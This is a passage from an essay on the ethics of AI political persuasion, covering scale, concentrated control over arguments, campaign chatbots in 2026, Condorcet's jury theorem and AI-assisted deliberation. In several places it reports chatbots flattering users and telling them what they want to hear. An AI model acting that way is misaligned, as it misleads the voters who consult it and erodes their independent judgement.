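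*Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful* (2024), a reply to Mitchell and Douglas, describes a layperson choosing between two theories of healthy eating, each with scientific support. She can give good reasons for whichever she adopts, but she can't judge which case is stronger. Her choice may therefore depend on which side reaches her first, and the wrong diet could ruin her health. Under Mitchell and Douglas's definition, the side that reaches her first has rationally persuaded her.

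Here it would help her to know something about the speakers. A dietitian's sincerity is only weak evidence for her advice, because people with badly mistaken views can be sincere too. It is stronger evidence if the dietitian used to recommend the other diet and gave it up when a large trial went against it, because this suggests that she would say something different if the evidence were different. An AI system could offer the same assurance without believing anything, if its answers reliably changed with the evidence. The yes campaign's chatbot can't, because it would recommend a yes vote whatever the evidence was.

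## Scale and control over which arguments people hear

A canvasser who gives a voter three sound reasons to support the driving charge, and answers her questions honestly, does nothing wrong. The yes campaign's chatbot could give the same reasons to everyone in the city. Even if each of these conversations is innocent, all of them together may not be. Someone who buys every newspaper in town at dawn keeps the news from everyone else, though buying a single copy would harm nobody. A critic of mass persuasion has to identify a similar problem that arises only when one actor persuades many people.

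Scale multiplies some wrongs without changing their nature. If leaving out the disabled brother's permit wrongs one voter, leaving it out a thousand times wrongs a thousand. Scale also raises the standard of care. Suppose one conversation in a thousand leaves the listener badly misinformed through an honest mistake. A canvasser who holds fifty conversations has about a 5 per cent chance of ever misinforming someone this way. A chatbot that holds a million will do so about a thousand times, and the campaign deploying it can know this in advance. The campaign therefore ought to look for these mistakes and correct them, while the canvasser can rely on her good faith.

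Mitchell and Douglas argue that online platforms have features "especially conducive" to wrongful rational persuasion. Tailored messages and audience-finding algorithms, for example, make it easy to repeat a wrong. Alice had to hear about Bertha's pregnancy before she could give her unwanted advice, but an advertiser can send the same advice to every woman whose searches suggest that she is pregnant, without having heard of any of them.

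These points don't apply to a persuader who chooses reasons fairly, checks them, and talks only to people who want to listen. Her neighbours having the same conversation did not make the voter's conversation any worse for her. If scale creates a further objection, the people entitled to make it are probably those outside the conversation, such as someone campaigning for a no vote who cannot get voters to listen.

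### The marketplace of arguments

McKenna develops an objection of this kind. He calls the arguments a society has available when it discusses an issue its "marketplace of arguments", and his worry about AI goes roughly like this:

1. Most disputed questions have good arguments on several sides.
2. Nobody can think of all these arguments alone, so people rely on others to produce them and pass them on. Newspapers, think tanks and universities do much of this work.
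3. People think well about an issue only if the supply is roughly representative. It should include the central arguments on every side and a proportionate number of the weaker ones.
4. People need time and effort to produce and spread arguments, but an AI system can generate huge numbers of them in minutes.
5. Only a few companies have the money, skills and infrastructure to build such systems.
6. So a few companies could decide which arguments are well represented.

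McKenna thinks this would be a problem even if the companies had good intentions. Suppose one of them sincerely believes in driving charges and has its systems produce excellent arguments for them. Everyone else would then discuss the subject using arguments that reflect one company's opinion. It would be worse if the company was wrong about which arguments were good.

McKenna admits that people will disagree about what a representative supply looks like. A philosopher who believes in objective moral truths will expect the balance of arguments to favour that view, and her opponents will expect the reverse. But people can recognise an extreme imbalance without agreeing on the ideal balance, for example if almost every argument they can find supports the same side.

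The fifth step is true of building AI systems but not of using them. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in a heavily Republican part of West Virginia in 2026, whose campaign used AI chatbots to text voters. Convos, which provides such chatbots, loads a campaign's speeches and press releases into the system and says its chatbot discusses nothing else. A tool like this may help an outsider more than a rival who can already afford staff. The company that built the underlying model can still decide which positions the model will not argue for. But if several companies sell models and each serves campaigns on both sides, no single company controls the balance of arguments that voters hear.

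The conclusion also does not follow directly from the fourth step. A million copies of the argument about buses add no new arguments, so they matter only if they take up attention that people would have given to something else. To dominate public discussion, a company would have to influence what people hear as well as what anyone can produce.

### Strength or reach

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, sees the danger in how persuasive AI could become. His 2024 article *Hypersuasion* gave the worry its name. According to McKenna's summary, Floridi expects AI to become significantly more persuasive than humans, partly because it can tailor its messages to each listener, and he expects serious political and social consequences.

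McKenna considers this alarmist, and thinks the quantity of AI's arguments matters more than their quality. Floridi's prediction about strength looks more plausible since the 2026 experiments, although tailoring does not seem to explain AI's lead in them.

Either worry can apply without the other. If AI were no more convincing than an ordinary leaflet, Floridi would have little to fear, but McKenna could still object to a leaflet that reaches every home when nobody else can afford to print one. Giving every campaign an equally powerful chatbot would reduce McKenna's worry, but Floridi could still fear for listeners who faced several very strong persuaders instead of one. The researchers behind the 2026 experiments say the open question is now "how, where, and on whose behalf" people will use this ability (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 462*), and the words "on whose behalf" point towards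 McKenna's concern.

### Unequal influence

Suppose the yes campaign's chatbot reaches most of the city and the no campaign cannot afford one. Each resident still has one vote. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not the Gerald Dworkin mentioned earlier) thought having equal votes mattered more than the difference in how many people each side could persuade.

In a 1987 essay on political equality, Dworkin distinguishes political impact from political influence. A person's impact is the difference she can make just by voting or choosing for herself. Her influence also includes the difference she can make by leading others to believe or vote as she does. A democracy can give citizens roughly equal impact by giving them equal votes. Dworkin argues that it should not try to give them equal influence, because some people will always be better informed, more committed or more eloquent than others.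 To equalize influence, it would have to stop people from trying to become more persuasive, which is a large part of taking politics seriously.

Dworkin knew that rich people often have more influence because they are rich, but he thought the injustice in such cases lay in the distribution of wealth. In a society with a fair distribution, he thought, unequal influence through argument need not be unjust. On this view, the no campaign has no complaint if it loses because the chatbot's reasons are better, but if it loses because a bus company owner paid for the chatbot, it may complain about how much money he has. Dworkin later defended limits on election spending, partly because citizens are not equal participants if some cannot get a hearing.

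Joshua Cohen, a political philosopher who has written on campaign finance, defends equal opportunity for political influence. He thinks two citizens who are equally able and motivated should have similar chances to influence a decision, even if one has more money. The results can still be unequal. If Maya and Frank have similar chances to address their neighbours and most people prefer Maya's arguments, Frank has no grounds for complaint.

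The difference between Cohen's view and Dworkin's early one is clearest when nobody holds wealth unjustly. Suppose a country has divided its wealth fairly, and a company builds such a good assistant that nearly everyone asks it about politics. The owners use the assistant to make good arguments for the policies they prefer. Dworkin's early argument gives their opponents little to object to. On Cohen's view, the opponents can complain that they could not get a comparable hearing however able and determined they were. Cohen's view seems right. The company earned its customers by building a useful product, but it is hard to see why this should also earn it a much larger say in the country's laws.

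In *Rule Over None II* (2014), Niko Kolodny argues that people cannot live together as social equals if some have more opportunity than others to influence the laws that bind them all. This would be a reason to care about opportunity even when the resulting decision is good. A defender of the company could reply that it rules nobody, since every listener can reject its arguments. That is a good answer to a listener, but a weaker one to an opponent whom nobody hears, because he has to obey the same laws and has had much less chance to affect them.

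Equal opportunity cannot mean equal time for every argument, though. A citizen who thinks the driving charge is a plot by bicycle manufacturers does not need as many listeners as Maya. But if she has fewer, it should be because people heard her argument and were not convinced, not because the owner of the only widely used assistant decided beforehand that nobody would hear it.

### Power that nobody checks

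A promise from the company to use its position well would not be enough for the political philosopher Philip Pettit. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that people are unfree if someone can interfere in their choices at will, even if that person never does. A slave with a kind master can do as he likes every day, but only because the master permits it. Pettit calls this domination, and his remedy is a check that the powerful person cannot ignore.

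This fits McKenna's claim that good intentions would not solve the problem. However, a company with a persuasive chatbot may not be able to interfere with anyone. Pettit does not treat giving honest reasons as interference, because it leaves the listener's options unchanged and helps her choose among them. A company that could only add sound arguments to a discussion would have a great deal of influence without dominating its listeners.

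An assistant that people rely on for information also gives its owner the power to leave things out. In later work, Pettit counts misrepresenting someone's options as a form of interference, alongside removing or replacing them. If the owner could make the assistant omit the permit whenever a user asked about disabled drivers, the owner could misrepresent the charge to all those users. On this reading, the republican objection applies to the power to withhold arguments, even while the owner withholds nothing.

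Newspaper editors have had the same power for centuries. Readers are less exposed to any one editor if they can easily buy a rival paper and if journalists elsewhere will report what the editor left out. It is harder for outsiders to report what an AI assistant leaves out, because they cannot read its private conversations. Users can still ask a second chatbot. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a man in Nashville who often checks one chatbot's information against another's. Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI on society, told NPR that this was better than asking the same model twice, but that he had seen no evidence that it works.

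OpenAI says that it monitors its models for bias to keep ChatGPT's answers politically neutral. Pettit would presumably welcome this and ask who could make OpenAI keep doing it. According to Batista, AI companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or how the models choose their sources, so users would struggle to notice if the policy changed.

### One system or ten million citizens

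Suppose a country is about to vote on a national driving charge, and someone has worked out a sound case for it. In one version, a single AI system explains the case to ten million people. In the other, ten million citizens explain it to each other. In both, the same number of people hear equally good reasons, and voters approve the charge.

Many people would be uneasy only about the first version. The number of people persuaded can't explain this, since it is the same in both. The use of a machine doesn't seem enough to explain it either, because people would have similar doubts about a single broadcaster whose programmes reached everyone.

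One difference is that citizens decide whether to repeat the case. Suppose everyone who is convinced explains it to three others. If half of those listeners are convinced, each round of conversations convinces one and a half times as many people as the last, and the case spreads through the country. If only a quarter are convinced, each round convinces a quarter fewer people than the last, and the case dies out. With the same success rate of one in four, the AI system still convinces 2.5 million of the 10 million people it talks to, because it doesn't rely on listeners to repeat the case.

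When people pass arguments to one another, the convincing ones spread best, even if they are wrong. A sound argument that is hard to follow might stop spreading because people don't understand it, when an AI system could have explained it at whatever length they needed. The system may therefore be better at spreading an argument already known to be sound, but people usually don't know that in advance. When citizens spread an argument, millions of them have a chance to stop a bad one, whereas the owner of an AI system makes that decision once for everybody.

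The second difference is that the owner controls what ten million people hear next. The owner can change the case overnight, drop the part about disabled drivers, or start arguing for something else. No citizen can do this to the others. The owner's power gives Pettit a reason to prefer persuasion by citizens even if the system's case never changes.

Citizens also have to listen to each other. If Maya explains the charge to Frank, he can tell her about his van, and she may mention it to the next person. A deployer can arrange for some of this listening too. Parsi phoned everyone who had expressed concern about his chatbot, and many of those who disagreed with him. He could do this because only about 400 people had replied, but no candidate could call millions.

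Real citizens are less independent than the example suggests. If all ten million repeat one organisation's leaflet word for word, that organisation has much of the power that worried us about the AI system. If people instead choose among twenty AI assistants with different owners, the AI case becomes more like the case of independent citizens. A bestselling book can reach ten million readers without much complaint because the same shops sell its rivals, but the complaint would be much stronger if the author owned all the shops.

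The most important differences are how many people independently decide what gets passed on, whether opponents have a comparable chance to be heard, and who can change the message. Making each conversation more honest does little to change any of these.

### What happened in real campaigns

These objections matter less if hardly anyone listens to AI's arguments. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that AI persuades people in experiments, but points out that researchers pay the participants to talk to a chatbot. He thinks getting people's attention is harder than persuading them.

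Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, persuasion by language models costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. A campaign with a million dollars could persuade about 13,000 to 21,000 people instead of 10,000. That would matter in a close race, but it is far from the collapse in costs that McKenna's fourth step might suggest, because finding someone to read an argument is still expensive even though writing one now costs almost nothing.

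Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and says that the persuasion seen in studies has not carried over to the real world. His evidence comes mainly from the November 2026 US midterm elections, and some of it is much stronger than the rest.

Campaigns and their supporters had spent less than $50,000 on AI-made ads in the 2024 cycle, according to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026). In the 2026 cycle they spent at least $187 million, more than 90 per cent of it in support of Republicans, many of whom lost. The strategists quoted in NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) did not think the ads had been decisive. But most of these ads showed invented scenes, such as a Democratic Senate candidate and his allies hiding inside a Trojan horse, so we can learn little from their failure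 about how voters respond to good reasons.

Counting winners is also a poor way to measure persuasion. An AI-made ad supporting Ken Paxton in the Texas Senate primary showed his opponent, John Cornyn, dancing with a Democrat, and Paxton won. He then lost the general election, in which his side also used AI-made ads. We can't tell from either result how he would have done without the ads.

Tadepalli's second piece of evidence, on campaign chatbots, is closer to the experiments. He writes that only 1.7 per cent of the voters one campaign texted responded, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed for an hour or more. In the CBS News report, these figures come from different sources. The first is from Parsi's campaign, which sent 23,000 texts and had conversations with about 400 people. The second, from Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, a firm that runs such chatbots for Democrats, covers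 people who reply to that firm's texts.

Santalucia also gives a higher response rate, 5 to 10 per cent, in KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026). His firm had by then sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one for every hundred texts. Both figures could be right if the firm texts people several times or does not count a brief reply as a conversation. Either way, most people ignore the chatbot. Even if one in ten of Parsi's 400 had switched to him, about the rate at which people changed their voting intentions in the Canadian and Polish experiments, he would have gained 40 votes.

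These figures don't measure whether anyone changed their mind, but they support Simon's point about attention. DT Next's *The year of the A.I. election that wasn't* describes an earlier, less successful attempt, in which an AI system phoned almost 1,000 Ohio voters in five minutes for a congressional candidate in 2024. Nearly all hung up within seconds of hearing a voice introduce itself as an AI volunteer.

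Tadepalli finds the polls most compelling. Republicans bought most of the AI ads, so they should have done better than their polls if the ads had changed minds late in the campaign, but they did worse. Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026) found that polls understated the Democratic margin by about four points on average across 27 races for governor and senator.

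This is weak evidence about persuasion. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, attributes most of the error to pollsters' models of who would vote, and puts the typical error since 1998 at about 2.8 points in either direction. Nobody could distinguish a one-point shift caused by AI from errors of that size, and the final polls would already reflect any minds AI had changed by then. The polls make a huge late effect unlikely, but a small effect could still decide a close race.

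Finally, Tadepalli looks at foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. In OpenAI's first report on them, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale measuring how far such campaigns spread. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Although these operations had little interest in giving sound reasons, they too failed to find an audience.

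Tadepalli describes the experiments fairly. He cites an earlier version of the study with the debaters, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), and his figure for AI's lead is close to the published results. The follow-up, which found that most of the effect had faded, supports his case. So does David Rand, a senior author of the election experiments, who says in Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) that about one in 25 American participants changed their voting intention, but warns that intentions are not the same as votes.

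So far there is no good evidence that AI persuasion has changed an election result, and there is fairly good evidence that few people are willing to listen to unsolicited AI messages. This should reassure people who fear that a campaign could persuade a whole country in a week, but it is less reassuring about AI systems that people choose to consult.

### The systems people ask

About half of American adults use AI chatbots, NPR reports, citing the Pew Research Center. In a September 2026 survey for the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, about one in five voters said they consulted chatbots about election news and voting. NPR followed a West Virginia man who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. The chatbot told him it shouldn't try to manipulate his political views or tell him how to vote, but offered to compare candidates by criteria he chose.

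A small bias in such a system could matter more than a campaign's best arguments. If 1.7 per cent of an electorate of a million people reply to a campaign's texts, as in Parsi's case, the campaign talks to 17,000 people. If it wins over one in ten, it gains 1,700 votes. If one in five voters consulted the same assistant, it would have the same effect by changing the votes of fewer than one in a hundred of those 200,000 people. The comparison is rough, because people use several assistants and many never ask about a particular race. But it shows why McKenna's worry about reach can be justified even if Tadepalli's evidence about campaigns is correct.

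A bias could also arise without anyone intending it. In Campaigns and Elections' *The 'Do My Own Research' Voter Has a New Research Assistant*, a political consultant describes asking Google's AI what Jack Ciattarelli, the Republican candidate for governor of New Jersey in 2025, would do about healthcare. The answer cited none of Ciattarelli's own pages, but it did cite a trade union federation and Planned Parenthood, which had both endorsed his opponent. The consultant blames the way Ciattarelli's website was built. A voter who read only that answer would have heard about his policy largely from other people. This is one example from someone who advises campaigns, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

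There is some evidence that assistants do not push everyone in the same direction. Batista thinks a chatbot may select material that reinforces the view a user already leans towards, and the man in West Virginia called ChatGPT "a people pleaser". An assistant that flatters Maya and Frank equally may serve both of them badly, but it does not favour either side of the referendum or give its owner's opinions extra weight.

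Pettit's objection would remain, because the owner could change this. Batista advises voters to hide their preferences when they ask a chatbot about an election, and to use a mode in which it has little information about them. That may stop the chatbot from telling them what they want to hear, but it won't show them which arguments the company has decided to leave out.

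## What happens to public debate

Suppose a company's popular assistant gives every resident who asks about the driving charge all the true and relevant reasons on both sides, so nobody has grounds to complain about the conversation. The city as a whole could still become worse at deciding such questions, because how well a group reasons depends partly on how its members' opinions are related and on whether they can hear and answer one another.

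### Mill on knowing one's own side

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives the classic account of what people lose when nobody argues with them. Mill observes that people admit they are fallible but rarely take precautions against it. Those who distrust their own judgement rely on whatever everyone around them believes, or on people they habitually defer to. In a passage that McKenna quotes, Mill writes, "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." In Mill's view, someone who cannot answer the reasons on the other side, or does not know them, has no grounds for preferring either opinion and should suspend judgement.

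Mill thought that even true opinions need to be disputed. Otherwise they become "dead dogma", which people repeat without being able to say why they believe it. His example is Christians who accept the precepts of the New Testament as sacred laws. He says that hardly one in a thousand uses them to guide or test his own conduct.

The voter could end up in a similar position. A year after the referendum, a friend asks her why drivers should keep paying when the new buses are half empty. She remembers that the chatbot had a good answer, but not what it was. She formed her belief for sound reasons, and it may still be true. But if everyone else who voted yes can't remember the answer either, the city will find it hard to tell whether the case for the charge still holds now that the facts have changed.

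Mill's standard is too demanding for individuals. Most people who believe that the earth goes round the sun would do badly in a debate with a well-prepared opponent, but it would be absurd for them to suspend judgement, because they can rely on astronomers, who know the arguments. McKenna therefore applies Mill's point to society as a whole. Even if one person can reasonably hold a view without knowing the case for and against it, something has gone badly wrong if nobody knows that case.

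A chatbot could also help with this problem. Mill thought that if an important truth had no opponents, people should imagine some and give them the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could invent. Frank can now ask a chatbot for such arguments whenever he likes. But Mill also wanted people to hear arguments from those who believe them and will defend them in earnest. Frank will keep pressing Maya to explain how he could deliver washing machines by bus, whereas a chatbot arguing against the charge will stop as soon as the user asks it to.

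### From convenience to lost understanding

McKenna builds his Millian Argument on these ideas. Writing let people store information outside their heads, and computers let them store far more of it, but somebody still had to read the material to produce a usable summary. A language model can produce the summary without anyone reading the material. If people come to depend on such summaries, they will have the main points without the supporting detail. They might then stop constructing and assessing arguments for themselves, and eventually lose the ability.

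McKenna is "in two minds" about this. He can imagine existing technology taking us part of the way there, but he does not see why the later steps should follow. People who have a machine that can construct arguments would not obviously stop constructing their own, examining evidence, or thinking critically about what they hear. Without an explanation of these steps, he finds the argument a bit alarmist. He fully accepts only that how we relate to accumulated information is changing enormously, and he compares this change to the invention of writing, whose consequences nobody at the time could have predicted.

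His doubts seem right about the final stage, in which people lose the capacity for critical thought. An earlier stage is much easier to explain. Suppose the city commissions a 300-page traffic study, and page 212 shows that the forecast depends on petrol staying expensive. In the past, a reporter or someone from the no campaign might have read that far because there was no other way to find out what the study said. If everyone now asks for a summary to save time, and the summaries leave out this assumption, nobody in the city knows about it, even though they can all still think critically. One person reading the full study would be enough to prevent this.

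### A hundred and one voters

A theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 shows more precisely how a group can become worse at finding the truth even as each member becomes better informed. It concerns questions with two answers, one of which is correct, such as whether the charge would reduce pollution. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and voters are right or wrong independently of one another, a majority is more reliable than any single voter, and its reliability increases with the size of the group.

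For example, if 101 independent voters are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If they all start to follow an adviser who is right 80 per cent of the time, each voter becomes more reliable. But they are now all right or all wrong together, so the majority is right only 80 per cent of the time.

The voters do not all have to follow the adviser for this to happen. In the following table, each voter follows the adviser with some fixed probability and otherwise relies on her own judgement:

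| Chance that a voter follows the adviser | Chance that she is right | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 98% |
| 10% | 62% | 96% |
| 25% | 65% | 83% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% |

Most of the damage is done by the time each voter has a 25 per cent chance of following the adviser. When the adviser is wrong, each voter then has only a 45 per cent chance of being right, so the majority is usually wrong too. In a very large electorate, the majority will almost always be wrong when the adviser is wrong, once the chance of following him exceeds one in six. Cato and Inoue (2022) note in *Are good leaders truly good?* that this threshold falls to 9 per cent if voters are right only 55 per cent of the time on their own.

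Cato and Inoue show that voters cannot avoid this by weighing the adviser's evidence against their own if they know he is more reliable than they are. Suppose the adviser's opinion favours the charge by 4 to 1 and a voter's own evidence opposes it by 3 to 2. The combined odds are 8 to 3 in favour, so she should be 73 per cent confident in the charge and vote yes, as she would have done if she had ignored her own evidence. Every other voter should reason the same way, so none of their own evidence affects the result. Voters who know that an adviser is less reliable than they are will ignore him, so Cato and Inoue conclude, paradoxically, that a bad leader may be better for democracy than a good one.

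This is a problem for rational persuasion in particular, because nobody in the example has misled anyone or reasoned badly. An adviser can give sound reasons and still be wrong one time in five, since true evidence sometimes supports a false conclusion. It would be odd to blame the voter for listening to him, because listening makes her vote more reliable.

However, the figure of 98 per cent depends on voters being independent, and real voters are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that a secret ballot does not make them independent, because even people who have never met may rely on the same evidence or think about a question using the same concepts. A misleading report will then lead many of them astray at once.

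Suppose the city's voters all read the same newspaper. Its evidence is good on four questions out of five, and each voter is right about those 70 per cent of the time. On the fifth question its evidence is misleading, and each voter is right only 20 per cent of the time. Each voter is therefore right 60 per cent of the time overall. But the majority is nearly always right on the first four questions and nearly always wrong on the fifth, so it is right about 80 per cent of the time. If these voters all switched to the adviser, the majority would be right at least as often, and each voter would be right more often.

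So the harm from a shared adviser depends on how independent people were before, and on whether they share one adviser at all. Estlund (1994), in *Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, argues that under certain conditions people can defer to opinion leaders and become more competent without losing their independence. In the simplest case, everybody has a different adviser and the advisers make different mistakes. If the 101 voters each had such an adviser who was right 80 per cent of the time, the majority would almost never be wrong. Using several AI assistants would help in the same way only if they tended to be wrong about different things.

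The voters could also tell each other what they know. The voter whose own evidence counted against the charge voted yes, so her ballot did not reveal that evidence. If she and the other hundred voters had shared their evidence at a public meeting, they could have combined it with the adviser's opinion and made a better decision than by relying on either alone.

### Arguments nobody else hears

Suppose a councillor tells a public meeting that the charge will pay for a bus every ten minutes, and a retired bus driver objects that the depot has no room for more buses. Everyone there hears both the promise and the objection, including people who would never have thought to ask about the depot. The local paper reports both, so if the extra buses still aren't running two years later, residents can remind the councillor of what she said.

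None of this happens if a chatbot makes the same promise to the voter at home. The bus driver cannot rebut a claim he has not heard, just as the no campaign could not rebut what the chatbot told her about her brother, which it never saw. There may be a transcript, but anyone who could use it to hold the campaign to its promise is unlikely to see it.

People who lose the vote also have more trouble understanding why. If Frank goes to the meeting, he can see that his neighbours heard his point about vans and were not convinced. He may think they are wrong, but he knows their reasons and can try again next year. If ten thousand people made up their minds in private conversations, he learns only the result, and not whether they considered van drivers and decided that clean air mattered more or the subject never came up.

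People have always discussed politics in private, and nobody wants to ban that. Public meetings also have serious faults. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, point out that these meetings favour people with time, confidence and rhetorical skill, and so exclude many working parents, shift workers and people who are not fluent in the language. A cleaner who starts work at four in the morning can ask a chatbot about the charge at a time that suits her, without worrying that her question sounds stupid.

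A private conversation with a chatbot can improve public debate if it helps a voter bring a better question to a public meeting than she would have thought of alone, but it harms the debate if she stays home because she feels she already has her answer.

### Why the process might matter

An adviser who was right 99 per cent of the time would do better than the 101 independent voters, so if only correct decisions mattered, the city should follow him. Many political philosophers would still object. Deliberative democrats hold that a collective decision is legitimate when it comes from reasoned exchange among free and equal citizens. They think counting votes is not enough, because citizens who impose laws on each other owe each other a justification. Jürgen Habermas, the best known of them, is associated with the idea of the force of the better argument.

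Frank's objection is that his neighbours are about to make him pay to drive into the centre, and he is entitled to hear from them why. The adviser's record gives him an excellent reason to believe the charge is a good idea, but it does not show that the people who voted for it considered what it would cost him or would have listened if he had told them.

Lazar and Cuéllar (2025) defend a strong version of this view. They think AI can help solve democracy's problems as well as contribute to them. But they argue that setting the agenda, forming a collective will and making the final choice are core functions of democracy, and that citizens cannot outsource them without undermining what makes them worthwhile.

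A critic could reply that people outsource public decisions all the time. Nobody debates how much weight a bridge can carry, and Frank does not feel insulted when an engineer works it out. But that question is purely technical, while the charge also requires residents to decide how much they care about clean air compared with cheap deliveries. An adviser could tell them how the charge would affect both, but they would still have to make that choice. They often make it without much deliberation now, so it would be unfair to compare AI with a debate that never takes place.

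Deliberation may also have good effects, whether or not it is valuable in itself. Enríquez and colleagues cite research showing that people who take part in organised deliberation learn more about policy, consider concerns they had overlooked and become more willing to accept outcomes they did not want. Even someone who cares only about results therefore has a reason to protect the process. Its value in itself is harder to assess. Few people would choose a fair and thorough debate that led to a disastrous policy over good advice that prevented it, but it seems reasonable to accept a slightly worse policy in order to decide it together.

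### Comparing chatbots with deliberative polls

Researchers have begun to measure whether AI changes people's opinions in the way that public deliberation does. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, as its standard. A random sample of citizens first answers questions about policy. They then read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups, question experts who disagree, and answer the same questions again. The change in their answers is meant to show how the public's views would shift if people had the time and information to consider the issues properly.

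Hewitt and colleagues took 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals covered taxes and benefits, climate and energy, voting rules, and the design of AI chatbots. The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans online and randomly assigned each to one of twelve topics and one of six language models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters discussed their topic with the model, while the rest talked to it about travel. The researchers did not ask the models to persuade anyone. They instructed the models only to keep their names and makers secret, and they encouraged participants to treat the models as discussion partners. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

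About 44 per cent of the participants who discussed policy said that the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, individual answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on the general political questions and 1.30 on the questions about AI. Some of that movement would have occurred anyway, because people rarely give the same answers twice. More importantly, average opinion on each proposal tended to move in the same direction as it had in the deliberative polls. There was no evidence of this pattern among the participants who talked about travel, so the content of the policy conversations seems to have caused it.

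Deliberation in the polls brought participants' opinions closer together, reducing their standard deviation, a measure of spread, by 0.13 points. After the conversations with AI, the standard deviation was 0.10 to 0.11 points higher than before, although this increase was not clearly larger than the control group's. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but did not change significantly after the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, which fellow citizens with opposing views are less likely to do, but they did not test this explanation.

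The lack of convergence is bad news for anyone who hopes that chatbots will reduce polarisation, but it is mildly reassuring about the 101 voters. If everyone had adopted a shared adviser's view, their opinions should have moved closer together. It is less reassuring that the six models had very similar effects on people's beliefs, even though participants rated some as much more accurate, compelling and enjoyable than others. People who consult different assistants may be getting much the same advice. The similar effects do not show that the models make the same mistakes, since six good advisers would also agree with one another.

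Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge several limits to using deliberative polls as a benchmark. No deliberative poll is free of bias, because somebody has to decide what goes into the briefing materials. The standard comes from Western liberal traditions, and all the participants were American. Old polls become unreliable as circumstances change, which is why the researchers left out immigration. A chatbot might sometimes influence people better than a deliberative poll would, in which case the benchmark would wrongly count against it. The researchers warn developers not to train models to match the polls, and admit that AI may change opinions through quite different mechanisms.

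That last point limits what the benchmark can show about public debate. Hewitt and colleagues call it procedural because people can accept it without agreeing on which policies are right, but it measures whether private conversations move average opinion in the same direction as a good public process. A chatbot could match the polls perfectly while its users never heard an opponent, answered a neighbour's objection or learned why anyone disagreed with them. A perfect match would be very good news for people who value deliberation only because it improves opinions, but it would leave out most of what matters to those who think citizens owe each other a hearing.

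### AI as a facilitator

AI could instead help people deliberate with each other. The best-known experiment used a system called the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues described in *Science* in 2024. Members of a small group in Britain each wrote their opinion on a political question. The system used these opinions to draft statements that the whole group might endorse. The members criticised the leading draft, and the system revised it. Participants preferred its statements to ones written by human mediators, and their views often moved closer together.

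This design avoids some of the problems with private persuasion. Everyone in the group sees the same statement, which is based on what the members wrote, not on a conclusion a deployer chose beforehand. But the members never spoke to one another. Frank and Maya could both endorse a sentence about "fair treatment for people who drive for work" without having explained anything to each other. Agreement also isn't always a sign of good deliberation, because the two may have a real conflict of interest that a well-written statement makes harder to see.

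Enríquez and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that language models can find areas of agreement, and argue more broadly for AI that helps people deliberate. They start from the premise that good deliberation is expensive. Citizens' assemblies usually have between 50 and 200 members, and even well-funded deliberative polls have only a few hundred participants. More people can speak in larger forums, but they seldom respond to one another.

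They see three tasks that AI could do cheaply for very large groups: prompting people to reflect before they comment, summarising and grouping thousands of contributions, and moderating the discussion so that it stays civil and no one dominates it. They also want AI to preserve people's agency, encourage mutual respect, promote equality and, above all, add to active citizenship without replacing it. Following Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, they want to keep language models well away from formal decisions. They also propose a useful rule that AI should make information easier to get but should not try to speed up thinking, because people need time to understand others' views and reconsider their own.

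Enríquez and colleagues maintain that none of the three tasks requires AI to make judgements on anyone's behalf. That seems too optimistic about summaries. If 4,000 residents comment on the driving charge and twelve of them describe how hard it is to get a disabled driver's permit, the system has to decide whether to mention the permits in a one-page summary. They also say that summaries by language models often underrepresent minority views, and that preserving those views is a difficult technical problem. A human clerk would face the same choice, but residents could ask her why she left the permits out.

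Another difficulty is that companies that earn money from attention have little reason to build systems that make people think again. People may prefer a system that agrees with them, and Enríquez and colleagues admit that user satisfaction can conflict with good deliberation.

Some critics doubt that polite discussion is the right model of democracy. Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* criticises an OpenAI proposal for representative groups of people to deliberate about AI. It objects that the groups would discuss questions the laboratories find troublesome, but not who decides when to release new models or who gets the money, and that their conclusions would not bind the company. In real democracies, the essay argues, people struggle over power and resources. This does not show that better discussion is worthless, but even an excellent discussion can leave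 out important decisions. A city could run a very good online forum about the colour of its new buses after the council and the bus company had already agreed the fare.

### Whose opinion it is

Citizens also use AI to express opinions, which affects what representatives can learn from them. LSE's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) presents an article on this by Chris Anderson and Elena Pro in *Perspectives on Politics*. They argue that AI tools can make it easier to take part in politics while making people's political judgement less independent. They say the tools can also help people reflect on what they want while making it harder to act on it effectively. They call this tension the autonomy paradox. Their article offers a framework and a research agenda for studying when AI supports citizens' judgement and when it replaces it, so it does not show how often either happens.

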